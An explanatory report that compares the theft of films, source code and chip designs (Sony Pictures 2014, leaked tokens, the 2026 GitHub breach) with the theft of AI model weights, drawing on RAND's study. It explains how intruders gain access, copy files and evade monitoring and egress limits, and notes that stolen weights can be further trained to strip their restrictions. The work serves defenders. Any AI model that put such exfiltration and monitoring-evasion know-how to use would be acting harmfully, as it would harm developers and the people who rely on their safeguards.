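# What thefts of large proprietary files show about the theft of AI model weights

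## Why thefts of films, source code and chip designs are compared with theft of model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training sets their values, and a computer combines them with a user's input to produce an answer. Developers store them as files, and anyone who can read those files can copy them. The files for the most capable models take up terabytes (one terabyte, or TB, is 1,000 gigabytes), and the developer's staff and servers use them every day.

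AI model weights are new, so the record of people stealing them is short. Film studios, chip makers, game developers and software companies have a much longer record of thefts. They also keep very large, valuable files that many people must open to do their jobs, and thieves have taken a good number of these files. Those thefts bear on whether the size of model weights protects them, and whether an owner can protect them at all when many people have to work with them.

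### How large the weights are

Each learned number is called a parameter, and the size of a weights file follows from how many there are and how precisely the file records each one:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The division by 8 is there because a byte is eight bits.

Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because it is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. The French company released them in October 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral says the model has 1 trillion parameters. Stored at 8 bits (1 byte) each, they take up 1 TB, and at 16 bits they take up 2 TB.

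Real files are close to this size. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also has 1 trillion parameters, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured its files at 958.52 GB. The model's documentation, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, describes an 8-bit format, so the formula is off by about 4 percent. Rounding in the parameter count and the two slightly different ways software counts gigabytes could easily explain the difference.

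The formula is less accurate when developers compress a model by storing each number at lower precision. For the 4-bit version of Mistral's model it gives 500 GB, but Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, reports about 610 GB, which works out at nearly 4.9 bits per parameter. Compressed formats usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision, which probably explains the difference. Lautier also lists versions by a third party at 302 to 378 GB and at 233 GB, and adds that nobody has published a measurement of how much this compression reduces quality.

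A trillion-parameter model can be stored at different sizes. The 16-bit file is more than eight times as large as the smallest version on Lautier's list. A thief who could run programs where the weights are stored might shrink them before moving them, though the loss of quality is unknown. Even the full 2 TB file fits on a portable drive, so its size can protect it only by making it harder to get off the owner's machines unnoticed.

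### Why RAND singled out the weights

AI companies have secrets worth stealing besides model weights, including their training data, source code and model architectures (the structure the weights fit into). RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts about how to protect frontier models. It focused on the weights for two reasons.

A thief who steals model weights gains the product of all the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training. Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights honestly must pay for all of it again. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By contrast, RAND estimated in 2024 that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would still need the model's architecture, but might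 be able to infer it from the weights.

The other reason is that weights look easier to defend than a model's architecture or training data. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the company never had exclusive control of it. Weights are big, and although staff use them constantly, RAND observes that most of this use does not require free read access to the full file. People can send a model questions through an interface that doesn't expose the weights.

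One of RAND's technical assumptions is that frontier models take terabytes of storage and will probably grow, "making their unauthorized duplication or theft easier to monitor or prevent." This is plausible, but the references RAND cites support only the claim that the files are large and growing. The history of other large files can help to check whether size makes files harder to steal.

The second question is how many people have access. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, imagined a company that gives 50 employees full read access and is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak the weights. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent (Nevo says 37). With 10 such employees it would be about 82 percent, and with 200, under 2 percent.

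The 98 percent is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. The calculation also treats employees' decisions as independent, which overstates the risk if the same things keep all of them honest. But it understates the risk by leaving out the chance that someone steals an honest employee's password. I would not rely on the exact figures, but it is hard to dispute that the chance of a leak rises quickly with the size of the team, even when each employee is very likely to be honest.

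### The stages of a bulk theft

A bulk theft has four stages: gaining access, finding and gathering the files, exfiltrating them, and using them. File size matters much more in some stages than in others.

Access often begins with a credential, a password, key or other secret that proves to a system who is asking for access. An access token is a credential that a system issues to a program or session. It works without anyone typing the password again, so a thief who copies one may never have to log in. Many companies add multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, such as approval on a phone. RAND notes that slightly more advanced deception of employees can defeat the most common versions of it. A thief can instead target a vendor, an outside company that receives copies of the owner's files to work on. The owner's own defences do little to protect those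 copies.

Once inside, the thief has to find the files and gather them. This is easy with source code, because programmers keep a project's code and its full history in a store called a repository. Anyone with read access can copy the whole repository. Weights may be easy to gather too, since they are already stored together as a set of very large files. They may also exist in more places than the owner remembers. RAND lists backups, leftover files from training and a researcher's "temporary" copy among the places where security could be weaker than it is for the main copy.

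An intruder may have a long time for this search. The time between an intrusion and its discovery is called dwell time. Nevo puts it at about 14 months for the SolarWinds hack, an espionage campaign that began in 2019 and spread through software updates. That is long enough to move a large file slowly.

Exfiltration means moving copied data out of the owner's systems to a place the thief controls, and it is the stage of a theft where file size matters most. Two terabytes leaving a building would be hard for a monitoring team to miss. An owner can also impose an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a network or data centre in a given time, though RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work. Some channels are too narrow for weights. Spies can infer secrets from a machine's power consumption or radio emissions, but many experts consider it infeasible to extract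 a whole frontier model that way. The same method can still yield the key that decrypts the weights, because the key is tiny however large the model is.

What happens after a theft depends on the type of file. Anyone can watch a stolen film, but exploiting stolen code takes a programmer. Extortion groups, which steal data and demand payment for not publishing it, may have no other use for the contents. Film companies can hide a different mark in each copy of a film, called a forensic watermark, to show whose copy leaked, which helps them find the culprit but does not undo the leak.

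Running stolen weights takes hardware that is expensive for a hobbyist but that a company or state can easily afford. Lautier reports that Mistral specifies four data-centre chips for the 4-bit version of its model, and Willison passes on a developer's report of a compressed Kimi K2 running on two high-end Apple computers. The developer of a stolen model can't monitor its use when someone runs it privately, and Nevo points out that further training can remove the model's built-in restrictions.

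### The main cases, and two kinds of volume

RAND itself relies on thefts from other industries. It lists 38 ways an attacker could get at weights, and for each one it searched for a real attack in which the method had worked. Its examples include an attack on Sony Pictures, an accidental exposure of data at Microsoft, and several attacks by Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers.

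The table sets out the cases that matter most here. "No figure" means that RAND's entry on the incident gives no volume.

| Case | Year | Kind of file | Claimed volume | Confirmed volume | Route, according to RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 2014 | Films, emails and company records | No figure | No figure | Malware that guessed passwords to spread between machines |
| Nvidia | 2022 | Chip and hardware files | No figure | No figure | Lapsus$: deception of individual staff, takeover of phone numbers and similar methods |
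| Samsung | 2022 | Source code for devices | No figure | No figure | Lapsus$: the same set of methods |
| Microsoft | 2022 | Source code | No figure | No figure | Lapsus$: the same set of methods |
| Rockstar Games | 2022 | Material from an unreleased game | No figure | No figure | Deception of staff, allegedly by the person who had breached Uber days earlier |
| Microsoft | 2023 | Backups of staff computers, passwords, internal messages | None: an accidental exposure | 38 TB exposed; RAND reports no theft | An access token that opened more data than intended |

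RAND collected these incidents to show that certain routes work, and the amount taken hardly matters for that purpose. It matters a great deal for the question about bulk, which the list cannot answer because of these gaps. The one large number in the list, 38 TB, is many times the size of a trillion-parameter model, but it is the amount of data left exposed and does not show that anyone moved or tried to move that much.

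Volumes from other sources are either claimed or confirmed. A claimed volume is the amount of data thieves say they took, which no owner, court or independent investigator has confirmed. A confirmed volume is the amount that one of these has established was taken or published. Claimed volumes may be too high, because an extortion group can make a more frightening threat by claiming a bigger theft. Nevo says that private companies often try to play down a breach, and that it can be hard to know exactly what the intruders took. A confirmed volume is therefore best read as a minimum.

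Mixing claimed and confirmed amounts would make the comparison with weights unreliable. Suppose a gang claims to have stolen 20 TB, but investigators can confirm only 50 GB. The claimed amount equals ten 16-bit copies of Mistral's model, while the confirmed amount is a fortieth of one copy. If the gang took only the confirmed amount, the case is almost no evidence of whether thieves can copy a terabyte-sized file out of a company unnoticed.

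Publicly known thefts are also a biased sample. Extortion groups need publicity, and leaked films and games are easy to notice, but spies want their thefts to stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The known cases are therefore mostly the work of thieves who wanted attention or did not mind it. The table is least likely to include a theft by someone who quietly copied a large file and meant to keep it.

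## The Sony Pictures hack of 2014 from entry to publication

Sony Pictures Entertainment is the Hollywood studio of the Japanese company Sony. In the autumn of 2014, intruders spent about two months in the studio's network, copied films, email and company records, and then wiped about half of its computers. Over the next three weeks they published some of the stolen files. The US government blamed North Korea, which had threatened retaliation over *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to kill the country's leader, Kim Jong-un.

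This account relies mostly on three sources. *Criminal Complaint*, by FBI agent Nathan Shields (2018), sets out the US case against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. It draws on forensic examination of Sony's machines and about 100 search warrants for email and social media accounts. *Targeted Destructive Malware*, an alert by the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, describes the malware (malicious software). The alert is now published online by CISA, the agency that absorbed US-CERT. *Sony Pictures*, Peter Elkind's (2015) investigation for Fortune magazine, covers the damage and the state of the studio's security. It is based on more than 50 interviews and, to a large extent, on the stolen documents.

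### Entry and spread

Shields traces the entry to an email that a Sony employee received on 25 September 2014. The sender posed as an executive of a real business and offered a link to a video. The link probably led to a program, named to look like a video, that let the intruders send commands to the computer once the employee ran it. Between 26 September and 6 October, Sony's systems connected seven times to one of the internet addresses built into the program, six of them through that employee's account. Shields says only that this "appears" to be how the intruders got in, because the link was dead by the time anyone examined the computer, but the email, the program and the connections fit that account well.

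*The Hacking of Sony Pictures*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), describes a different route, in which employees typed their Apple passwords into a fake login page and the intruders tried the same passwords on Sony accounts. This version rests on press reports, so it is weaker than one based on the employee's hard drive. Both could be true, since the intruders sent many deceptive emails. On 15 October, almost three weeks after the first connection, a Sony employee received one from someone posing as a student who wanted a job, so the intruders apparently still wanted more ways in.

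The intruders spread using a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. According to CISA, the worm guessed passwords for the folders that Windows computers share over an office network. When a guess succeeded, it copied itself to the new machine, ran there, and reported back to the intruders. The copies CISA lists have creation dates of 1 October 2014, less than a week after the first email. Programmers can fake these dates, but this one fits the rest of the timeline.

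CISA's alert identifies the victim only as a "major entertainment company", which SecurityWeek took to be Sony in *Hackers Used Sophisticated SMB Worm Tool to Attack Sony*. Shields gives firmer evidence that it was Sony. Investigators found three versions of a worm called Brambul at the studio, and Brambul spreads the same way as the worm in the alert.

A worm of this kind depends on weak passwords. Flashpoint, a security company that tracked the leaks until 13 December, found passwords like "sony12345" on critical systems. The intruders also had real credentials. The wiping program that CISA describes contained usernames and passwords for reaching other machines, so someone had collected them beforehand. Steinberg and colleagues cite a CNN report that investigators believed the intruders had a senior IT employee's credentials. It is not known how much of the network the intruders opened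 by guessing passwords and how much by using stolen credentials.

By November the hackers knew the network well. One piece of their malware contained the names of about 10,000 Sony computers, and five of their scripts seemed to target the studio's Unix and Linux machines. Shields infers that they had explored the network for some time before attacking it.

### Copying and destruction

The copying is the least documented stage. The wiping destroyed so much evidence that investigators could not fully reconstruct what the intruders had done. According to Shields, connection logs showed when data had left, but he gives neither the dates nor the amounts. Steinberg and colleagues write that the transfers went on for months but name no source. If the intruders first got in through the September email, they had at most 60 days.

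The thieves seem to have kept copying files until the end of the intrusion. They took the whole mailbox of Amy Pascal, the studio's co-chairman, and the newest message in its inbox dates from 23 November. Flashpoint concludes that they probably copied the mailbox that day.

By then the hackers had contacted Sony's senior executives, who received an email on Friday 21 November that threatened the company and demanded "monetary compensation" for damage it did not explain. Nothing in Shields's account suggests that Sony connected the email with an intrusion.

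The destruction began at about 7 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 24 November. Employees who logged on heard the sound of gunshots and saw a threat from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. The message linked to long lists of files, and Sony confirmed that they matched files on its servers. Elkind reports that within an hour the malware had erased 3,262 of the studio's 6,797 personal computers (48 percent) and 837 of its 1,555 servers (54 percent). It also destroyed the software that each machine needs to start. CISA's alert lists 24 November as the wiping program's creation date, so the intruders may have finished it only hours earlier.

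Sony disconnected between 7,500 and 8,000 workstations to contain the damage, according to Shields. That is more than Elkind's total for personal computers, so the two sources must be counting differently.

The studio went back to fax machines and paid its 7,000 employees with paper checks. Steinberg and colleagues report that staff had no access to company computers for at least a week and that rebuilding the network took more than two months. They call the revenue lost to the leaks unknown. *Fury*, a war film that was still in cinemas, was illegally downloaded more than 1.2 million times in four days, but nobody knows how many of the downloaders would otherwise have bought a ticket.

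The wiping caused most of this disruption. A thief who only wanted the files would have skipped that step, and Sony might then have learned of the theft much later or never.

### How much the thieves took

The leaks began with films on 26 November. Elkind counts five films, four of them unreleased, and nine batches of confidential files over three weeks. Flashpoint measured the first seven batches.

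| Date in 2014 | Main contents | Size to download | Size unpacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November | Films | Not given | Not given |
| 1 December | Personnel records | 24.9 GB | 26.4 GB |
| 3 December | Passwords, security certificates, lists of machines | 1.2 GB | Not given |
| 5 December | Financial records and contracts | 107 GB | 162 GB |
| 8 December | Two executives' mailboxes | 2.8 GB | 7.3 GB |
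| 10 December | Business and anti-piracy documents | 5 GB | Not given |
| 10 December | The general counsel's mailbox | Not given | 3.8 GB |
| 13 December | An executive's working folders and business documents | Not given | 6.5 GB |

If a batch's download size or unpacked size is missing, the other can be used in its place. The seven batches then total about 150 GB to download and a little over 210 GB unpacked. Five films at a generous 10 GB each would add 50 GB, bringing the confirmed volume to roughly a quarter of a terabyte. This excludes anything the thieves released after 13 December. Shields mentions one such release, on 17 December, but doesn't give its size.

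The claimed volumes are far larger. Soon after the attack, the thieves told Flashpoint by email that they had taken more than a dozen terabytes. On 5 December they offered a part of "Sony Pictures internal data the volume of which is tens of Terabytes", which could mean all the data Sony held or only what the thieves had copied. Later accounts often report that the thieves claimed more than 100 terabytes, while some press reports put the amount stolen at 11 terabytes.

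Neither Sony nor the FBI has confirmed any of these totals. The documents in the table add up to less than 2 percent of even a dozen terabytes.

The larger claims could be true, since the file lists covered hundreds of servers and a film studio has many large video files to steal. But the lists prove only that the thieves had access to the servers. Listing files takes far less time and bandwidth than copying them. As extortionists, the thieves also had reason to exaggerate.

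A quarter of a terabyte is about one eighth the size of the 16-bit version of Mistral Large 4, the trillion-parameter model from the previous section, and about the same size as its smallest compressed version. The Sony case is good evidence that thieves can remove that much data from a large company without being stopped. It is a precedent for stealing the full 2 TB only if the unconfirmed claims of a larger theft are true.

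### What the files show about Sony's storage

Sony kept unreleased films where someone who had broken into an office computer could eventually reach them. The studio used security features in the leaked copy of *Annie* to identify it as its own pre-release version, but those features had not prevented the leak. The intruders also broke into and then wiped a server that held a copy of *The Interview*, though they never released the film. Steinberg and colleagues attribute the breadth of the theft partly to the studio's habit of keeping many types of data on the same servers, regardless of how sensitive they were.

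The leaked email consisted of complete mailboxes, each a single file of 3.5 to 3.8 GB. The general counsel's mailbox held more than 41,000 messages in the inbox and 36,000 in the sent folder. Elkind reports in the second part of his investigation that the studio left up to seven years of email unencrypted on its servers because staff used it as an archive for contracts and business records. Staff could log in to email without multi-factor authentication. In autumn 2014, Sony announced that it would keep messages for only two years to make the system run better, and employees protested.

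Many copies of personnel records had spread through the company. The first leaked batch contained 47,426 different Social Security numbers, the US identity numbers that criminals use to impersonate people. Flashpoint reports that 3,253 of them appeared more than 100 times each. Protecting the main personnel database would not have protected the numbers in other files. The leaks also exposed salaries and, according to a Bloomberg report that Flashpoint cites, the health conditions and medical costs of as many as 34 employees. Some medical details concerned employees' children.

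Sony's passwords were in ordinary spreadsheets and Word documents with names like "Computer Passwords", including, according to Elkind, those of IT administrators. Flashpoint counted about 500 readable credentials in the batch of 3 December. (It thinks the thieves, not Sony, created the "Password" folder that the press ridiculed.) The archive with these credentials was only 33.7 MB, yet Flashpoint thought this batch might be the most sensitive up to that point. An egress limit strict enough to slow the theft of a film would hardly delay a file that small, though the passwords in it could help a thief reach everything else.

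### Why nobody noticed the copying

Sony said the attack was too sophisticated to catch. Its spokesman told Elkind that, according to Kevin Mandia, the consultant Sony had hired, the exfiltration methods were "virtually undetectable". The spokesman also quoted an FBI official who had told the US Senate that the malware would probably have got past 90 percent of the defences in private industry.

Sony was paying Mandia, and the FBI official was talking about malware, not about large amounts of data leaving a network. Even the malware may not have been very unusual. Flashpoint points out that antivirus software recognises known malware, so a few small changes can hide an old program.

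The connection logs are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could have detected the transfers. If investigators could tell from the logs when confidential data had left, then Sony's systems had recorded the theft. Recognising it in time would still have been much harder than finding it afterwards, when everyone knew it had happened.

In September 2014, auditors from PricewaterhouseCoopers reported that one firewall and 148 routers, switches and web servers had gone unmonitored for months after Sony moved the studio's security monitoring from an outside company to its own corporate team a year earlier. The studio's network included 30 data centres, and Elkind reports that IT staff had trouble keeping track of the equipment.

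This is suggestive, but nobody has shown that the stolen files passed through those devices, or that the devices were still unmonitored when the copying began. Other monitoring worked, since the corporate team alerted the studio to 193 incidents in ten months.

Steinberg and colleagues offer the more specific explanation that the thieves kept their uploads slow enough to blend in with the studio's normal transfers of film and video, but they give no source for this either. This is plausible for the confirmed volume, which comes to only about 4 GB a day over 60 days. Hiding 100 TB would have been much harder. An AI company that often sends very large files between data centres could have the same difficulty noticing a slow copy of its weights among its ordinary traffic.

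### Who did it

The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December 2014, less than four weeks after the attack. Many people had doubted its involvement in the weeks before, for several reasons. The first email asked for money and did not mention *The Interview*. The public message demanding that Sony stop the film came only on 8 December, through a different channel from the earlier ones, and some observers suspected that it was fake. Flashpoint also cites a Wired article that called a North Korean link unlikely, and a Reuters report of 9 December that the FBI had not yet attributed the attack to anyone. Flashpoint could not tell whether one group had changed its public persona or several groups had access to the network. A North Korean spokesman denied responsibility but said the attack might be a "righteous deed" by sympathisers.

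Evidence that Shields published in 2018 shows that on 26 November 2014, two days after the attack, Sony staff received an email from the same "God'sApstls" who had asked for money. The sender claimed to lead the Guardians of Peace and included links to genuine stolen files, so an unrelated group is unlikely to have made the demand for money.

Shields also connects the theft with the film. In September, social media accounts had posted links to malware on the Facebook pages of the film's actors. The malware was on a web server that the attackers had hacked, and on 5 December someone used the same server to send an email offering stolen Sony data. North Korean internet addresses had accessed some of the accounts that posted the links. One of those addresses had also scanned a Sony web server on 22 September, three days before the email that probably let the intruders in.

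Other evidence comes from the malware. Shields found that it had similarities to the programs used to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and to WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017. That year US-CERT listed Destover, the malware that wiped Sony's computers, among the tools of Hidden Cobra, the US government's name for North Korean state hackers.

Each of these links would be weak alone. Attackers can route traffic through another country and reuse other people's code. The link to the successful email of 25 September is also fairly indirect, because it depends on false address details that the sender had used for several accounts and on a service for hiding internet addresses. But faking all of this evidence together would take an elaborate deception, and North Korea had an obvious motive.

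The complaint is 172 pages long and unusually detailed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department announces charges against North Korean in 2014 Sony hack* (2018). Still, Shields wrote it to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. Park was thought to be in North Korea when the charges became public, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018), so a trial was unlikely.

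The intruders got into Sony with a deceptive email and spread by guessing passwords, neither of which takes a government's resources. Sony's chief executive argued that no company could have stopped a foreign government, but Kim Masters (2015), introducing Elkind's investigation on the radio, reported one expert's view that "midlevel students" could have carried out the attack. Elkind is more cautious, and thinks that Sony's security was probably no worse than that of many other companies and that no one can know whether perfect defences would have kept these attackers out.

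## Open servers, exposed keys and stolen developer tokens

The intruders at Sony had to get through a network of thousands of machines. A thief who wants source code can often skip that work, because one credential may open nearly all of a company's repositories. Some thieves have found a server the owner left open, and others have used a key an employee published by mistake. In 2025 and 2026, many thieves stole access tokens from programmers' computers.

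### Why one credential can be enough

Most companies manage their code with Git, a program designed to copy whole repositories. Copying a repository, which programmers call cloning, is the normal first step when someone joins a project, so there is no obvious reason for a server to refuse a request to do it. Cloning thousands of repositories in a day is unusual, but the owner will notice only if someone is watching for it.

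Read access also tends to be broad. GitHub, where many companies keep their code, lets every member of an organisation read all of its repositories unless the owner changes the setting. Companies have good reasons to keep this default, since engineers reuse each other's code and trace faults from one project to another, but it can make a junior employee's credential as useful to a thief as a senior engineer's. If the credential is a token, multi-factor authentication may not stop the thief, because the employee has usually passed that check before the site issues the token.

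The code can contain further credentials, because programmers sometimes write passwords and keys, called secrets, directly into a program. Deleting a secret later does not remove it from the repository's history, so a thief who clones the repository still gets it.

### Servers left open

In October 2021, an anonymous user published 125 GB of data from Twitch, Amazon's live-video site, including source code and records of payments to broadcasters. Twitch said a faulty change to a server's configuration had exposed the data to the internet, where an outsider found it. Earlier that year, Nissan North America had left a code server online with its default username and password. The company took the server down after copies of the code for its mobile apps and internal tools began to circulate.

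Neither theft required malware or a deceived employee. The owners could have prevented both by checking which of their servers strangers could reach.

### Keys published by mistake

The largest exposure of this kind involved Microsoft's AI researchers, who in 2020 posted a link on GitHub so that anyone could download some image-recognition models. The link contained an access token for the whole storage account, which held 38 TB, including backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link and told Microsoft on 22 June 2023, when it had been public for almost three years. Microsoft cancelled the token two days later.

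The token had an expiry date, but someone had extended it to 2051. GitHub's automatic search for published secrets had flagged the link, but Microsoft said the finding was wrongly dismissed as a false alarm. Nobody has shown that a thief copied any of the data.

Mercedes-Benz made a similar mistake. In January 2024 the security company RedHunt Labs found a token in an employee's public repository that gave access to the source code on the carmaker's internal GitHub server. The token had been there since September 2023. In June 2024 an anonymous user published what they described as 270 GB of code from The New York Times, taken from about 5,000 repositories. The newspaper confirmed the theft and traced it to a credential for an outside code platform that had been exposed that January.

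Security agencies make this mistake too. *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (Krebs, 2026) describes a CISA contractor who kept a public repository called "Private CISA" for almost six months. It held 844 MB of data, including administrative keys to three government cloud servers and a list of passwords for dozens of internal systems. After Krebs alerted the agency in May, CISA took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys and many of the other secrets. MeriTalk's *CISA Details Lessons Learned From GitHub Credentials Leak* reports that the agency had no plan for such a leak and had to write one during the response. CISA found no sign that anyone had used the credentials outside its own systems.

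Strangers do copy code that is made public by accident, though. In 2022 a contractor for the US Department of Veterans Affairs copied the department's code to a personal GitHub account and made it public. According to anonymous sources in FedScoop's *VA investigates breach after federal contractor publishes source code*, computers at six foreign internet addresses cloned it, and the department learned of the exposure only after 66 days. The department acknowledged that the code contained credentials but disputed that they put its data at risk.

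GitGuardian, the company that found the CISA repository, counted 23.8 million newly exposed secrets in public GitHub code in 2024, a quarter more than the year before. It found that 70 percent of the secrets it had detected in 2022 still worked. GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, so it benefits from reporting large numbers, but its count leaves out private repositories, where programmers are probably less careful.

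Thieves can search public code automatically too. Clubic's *Le géant allemand SAP visé par une cyberattaque* reports that in November 2026 Microsoft warned of attackers who searched GitHub for keys with an AI tool called ARTEX and then used the keys to enter cloud systems. In one case this took five minutes, so an owner who needs two days to cancel a key would be far too slow to stop such an attack.

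### How thieves reached GitHub's own code

In May 2026 thieves copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. They reached the repositories through two other software projects, and each theft of credentials made the next one possible.

Hsu's *Postmortem* reconstructs the first part of the chain for Nx, a maker of programming tools. On the evening of 11 May (UTC), attackers released 84 malicious versions of software packages from TanStack, a collection of free components for building websites. Seventy-seven minutes later, an Nx contributor working on an unrelated project installed one of them during a routine update. That project had a rule against installing any package less than seven days old, which would have blocked the malicious version, but its outdated installation program ignored the rule without giving a warning. The malware found the contributor's GitHub token and was using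 it within 74 seconds.

The attackers used the token to add malicious code to Nx's repositories and delete records of automated jobs. Someone used the token again on 15 May with different software, which could mean that another person had bought it. The last recorded use was just after midnight on 16 May, a little over four days after the theft by Hsu's timestamps, although he gives the interval as five days and four hours. GitHub's logs had recorded the suspicious activity, but nobody at Nx was monitoring them.

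On 18 May at 12:30 the attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. They uploaded it as the contributor whose token they had stolen. Nx required a second person to approve releases of its main products but had not yet applied that rule to this extension. The upload also passed Microsoft's automated checks.

A member of the Nx team noticed it only because Microsoft's marketplace emails publishers after every upload, and this email was unexpected. The team removed the extension from that marketplace at 12:47. A second marketplace, Open VSX, sends no such emails, and the poisoned version stayed there until 13:09. Microsoft counted 28 installations, while Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations. Hsu could not yet explain the gap.

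One of the infected computers belonged to a GitHub employee. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub confirms breach of 3,800 internal repos* (2026) explains that extensions are a good hiding place for malware because they have broad permissions and run next to a programmer's code and credentials, where most security tools can't see them. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026) reports that the extension collected tokens from the employee's machine and that the thieves used them to clone the repositories. These contained source code, installation scripts and details of GitHub's internal configuration.

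In *Investigating unauthorized access to GitHub-owned repositories*, Wales (2026), GitHub's head of information security, writes that the company detected the infected machine on 18 May, isolated it, and began replacing its most important credentials the same day. The thieves, a group called TeamPCP, claimed to have taken about 4,000 repositories and put the code up for sale. Wales calls a claim of about 3,800 "directionally consistent" with the investigation. That is weaker than an exact count, but this is still one of the better confirmed thefts.

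The thieves probably took thousands of repositories within two days. If the employee's machine became infected on 18 May, they had less than 19 hours left in that day, even by California time. Sophos and SiliconANGLE date the detection to 19 May, which would give the thieves up to a day more, and the stolen credentials could have worked until GitHub replaced them. GitHub has not published the total size of the repositories, so the case is little evidence of how quickly someone could move a terabyte.

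After GitHub had shut the thieves out, it announced that it was replacing the key it uses to sign GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of its software that customers run themselves (Wales, 2026, *調査報告：GitHub Enterprise Serverサイニングキーローテーション*, a Japanese notice that includes an update of 26 May). The signature lets customers check that an update comes from GitHub. Administrators had to install the new key before they could apply future updates.

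The poisoned extension looked for more than GitHub tokens. Hsu's list of its targets includes credentials for the major cloud providers and for programs that store other passwords. The cloud credentials matter because an AI company may keep its model weights in cloud storage instead of a code repository, and a programmer's computer could hold a key to that storage.

### Other thefts in 2025 and 2026

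The GitHub theft was one of several in just over a year. The table separates what the thieves claimed from what the companies have confirmed. A dash means the cited reports give no claimed volume.

| Company | Reported | Claimed volume | What the company has confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | October 2025 | 570 GB (compressed) from 28,000 repositories | "Some data" copied |
| Target | January 2026 | 860 GB | No volume, though employees recognised a 14 MB sample |
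| Grafana | May 2026 | – | Part of its source code |
| GitHub | May 2026 | About 4,000 repositories | Roughly 3,800 repositories |
| CrowdSec | September 2026 | – | About 170 repositories |
| Meta | October 2026 | – | Code and business data, with personal data on about 1,500 people |
| 1Password | November 2026 | – | Source code and some customers' account records |
| SAP | November 2026 | – | Suspicious activity, but no theft of code |

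Only two of the entries give a size in gigabytes, and both figures come from the thieves. Red Hat, a business software company, lost data from a server that its consultants used for work with customers. Red Hat ran the server itself, using software from GitLab, a competitor of GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Red Hat Confirms GitLab Instance Hack, Data Theft* does not report how the thieves got in, so the theft may not have involved a stolen token.

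The evidence for the size of the Target theft is even weaker. Leong reports in *Target Employees Confirm Massive 860GB Source Code Leak Is Real* that current and former employees of the American retailer recognised internal servers and engineers' names in the leaked material. But the thief had published a sample of only 14 MB, less than 0.002 percent of the claimed 860 GB. A genuine sample proves only that the thief had some of Target's code. Target moved its code server behind a private network after the report, which suggests that people could previously reach it from the open internet. Some researchers suspect that malware on an employee's computer led to the theft, but nobody has established the connection.

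Even if both claims are accurate, each theft involved less data than Kimi K2's files (958.52 GB). These cases show that thieves can copy a company's code in bulk, but not that they can take a terabyte.

Grafana, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, confirmed that thieves had used a leaked GitHub token. ThaiCERT's *Grafana Discloses Security Breach After Attackers Used Leaked GitHub Token* (2026) reports that the company cancelled the token and refused to pay a ransom but did not say how long the thieves had access.

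The thieves who took data from Meta's GitHub also used an employee's stolen credential, according to Cybernews' *Personal data stolen from Meta’s GitHub*. Meta said that personal information made up 1 percent of the stolen data and that employees had put it on GitHub by mistake. Most of the people affected were Meta's own US staff, as *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports.

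The theft at SAP, Germany's largest software company, is the least certain. Der Spiegel reported on 26 November 2026 that attackers had stolen employees' tokens and used them to copy and alter SAP's code on GitHub. The report relies on an insider's account, which Presse Augsburg summarises in *SAP von IT-Sicherheitsvorfall betroffen*. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *SAP stays tight-lipped on breach of its GitHub environment* (2026), SAP mentioned only "suspicious activity" and said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' business data. The statement neither confirms nor denies that anyone took code.

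SAP's reported response suggests a serious intrusion. According to the newspaper Handelsblatt, the company restricted access to GitHub, halted automated development work and replaced the keys that certify its software. Still, SAP publishes a lot of open-source code on GitHub, and Infobae's *SAP detectó un ataque donde hackers habrían copiado y alterado su código* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the intruders reached anything private. There are no reports that altered code got into products SAP delivered to customers. Der Spiegel's sources thought the attackers might have used AI agents, but nobody has confirmed this.

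### What limited the damage

Narrow permissions made the clearest difference at CrowdSec, a French security company. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) traces the theft to the same poisoned TanStack packages that reached Nx, OpenAI and Mistral. The stolen token belonged to an employee who had just left. CrowdSec had closed his other accounts but kept his GitHub access open so he could finish some work. A thief copied the repositories on 22 May, three days before the company removed him from GitHub.

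The stolen code contained one cloud credential that still worked from outside, and it could only send messages to a single notification channel. Someone tried the credential in August and got no further. No similar limit restricted what a thief could do with the code, and CrowdSec learned of the theft only after the code appeared on a forum on 16 September, 117 days after it was copied.

The access stolen from 1Password, which makes a password manager, included permission to change code. Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026) reports that the attacker added malicious code to the company's services, which then downloaded customers' names, email addresses and other account data. Read-only access would have let the attacker copy the source code but not reach the customer records this way.

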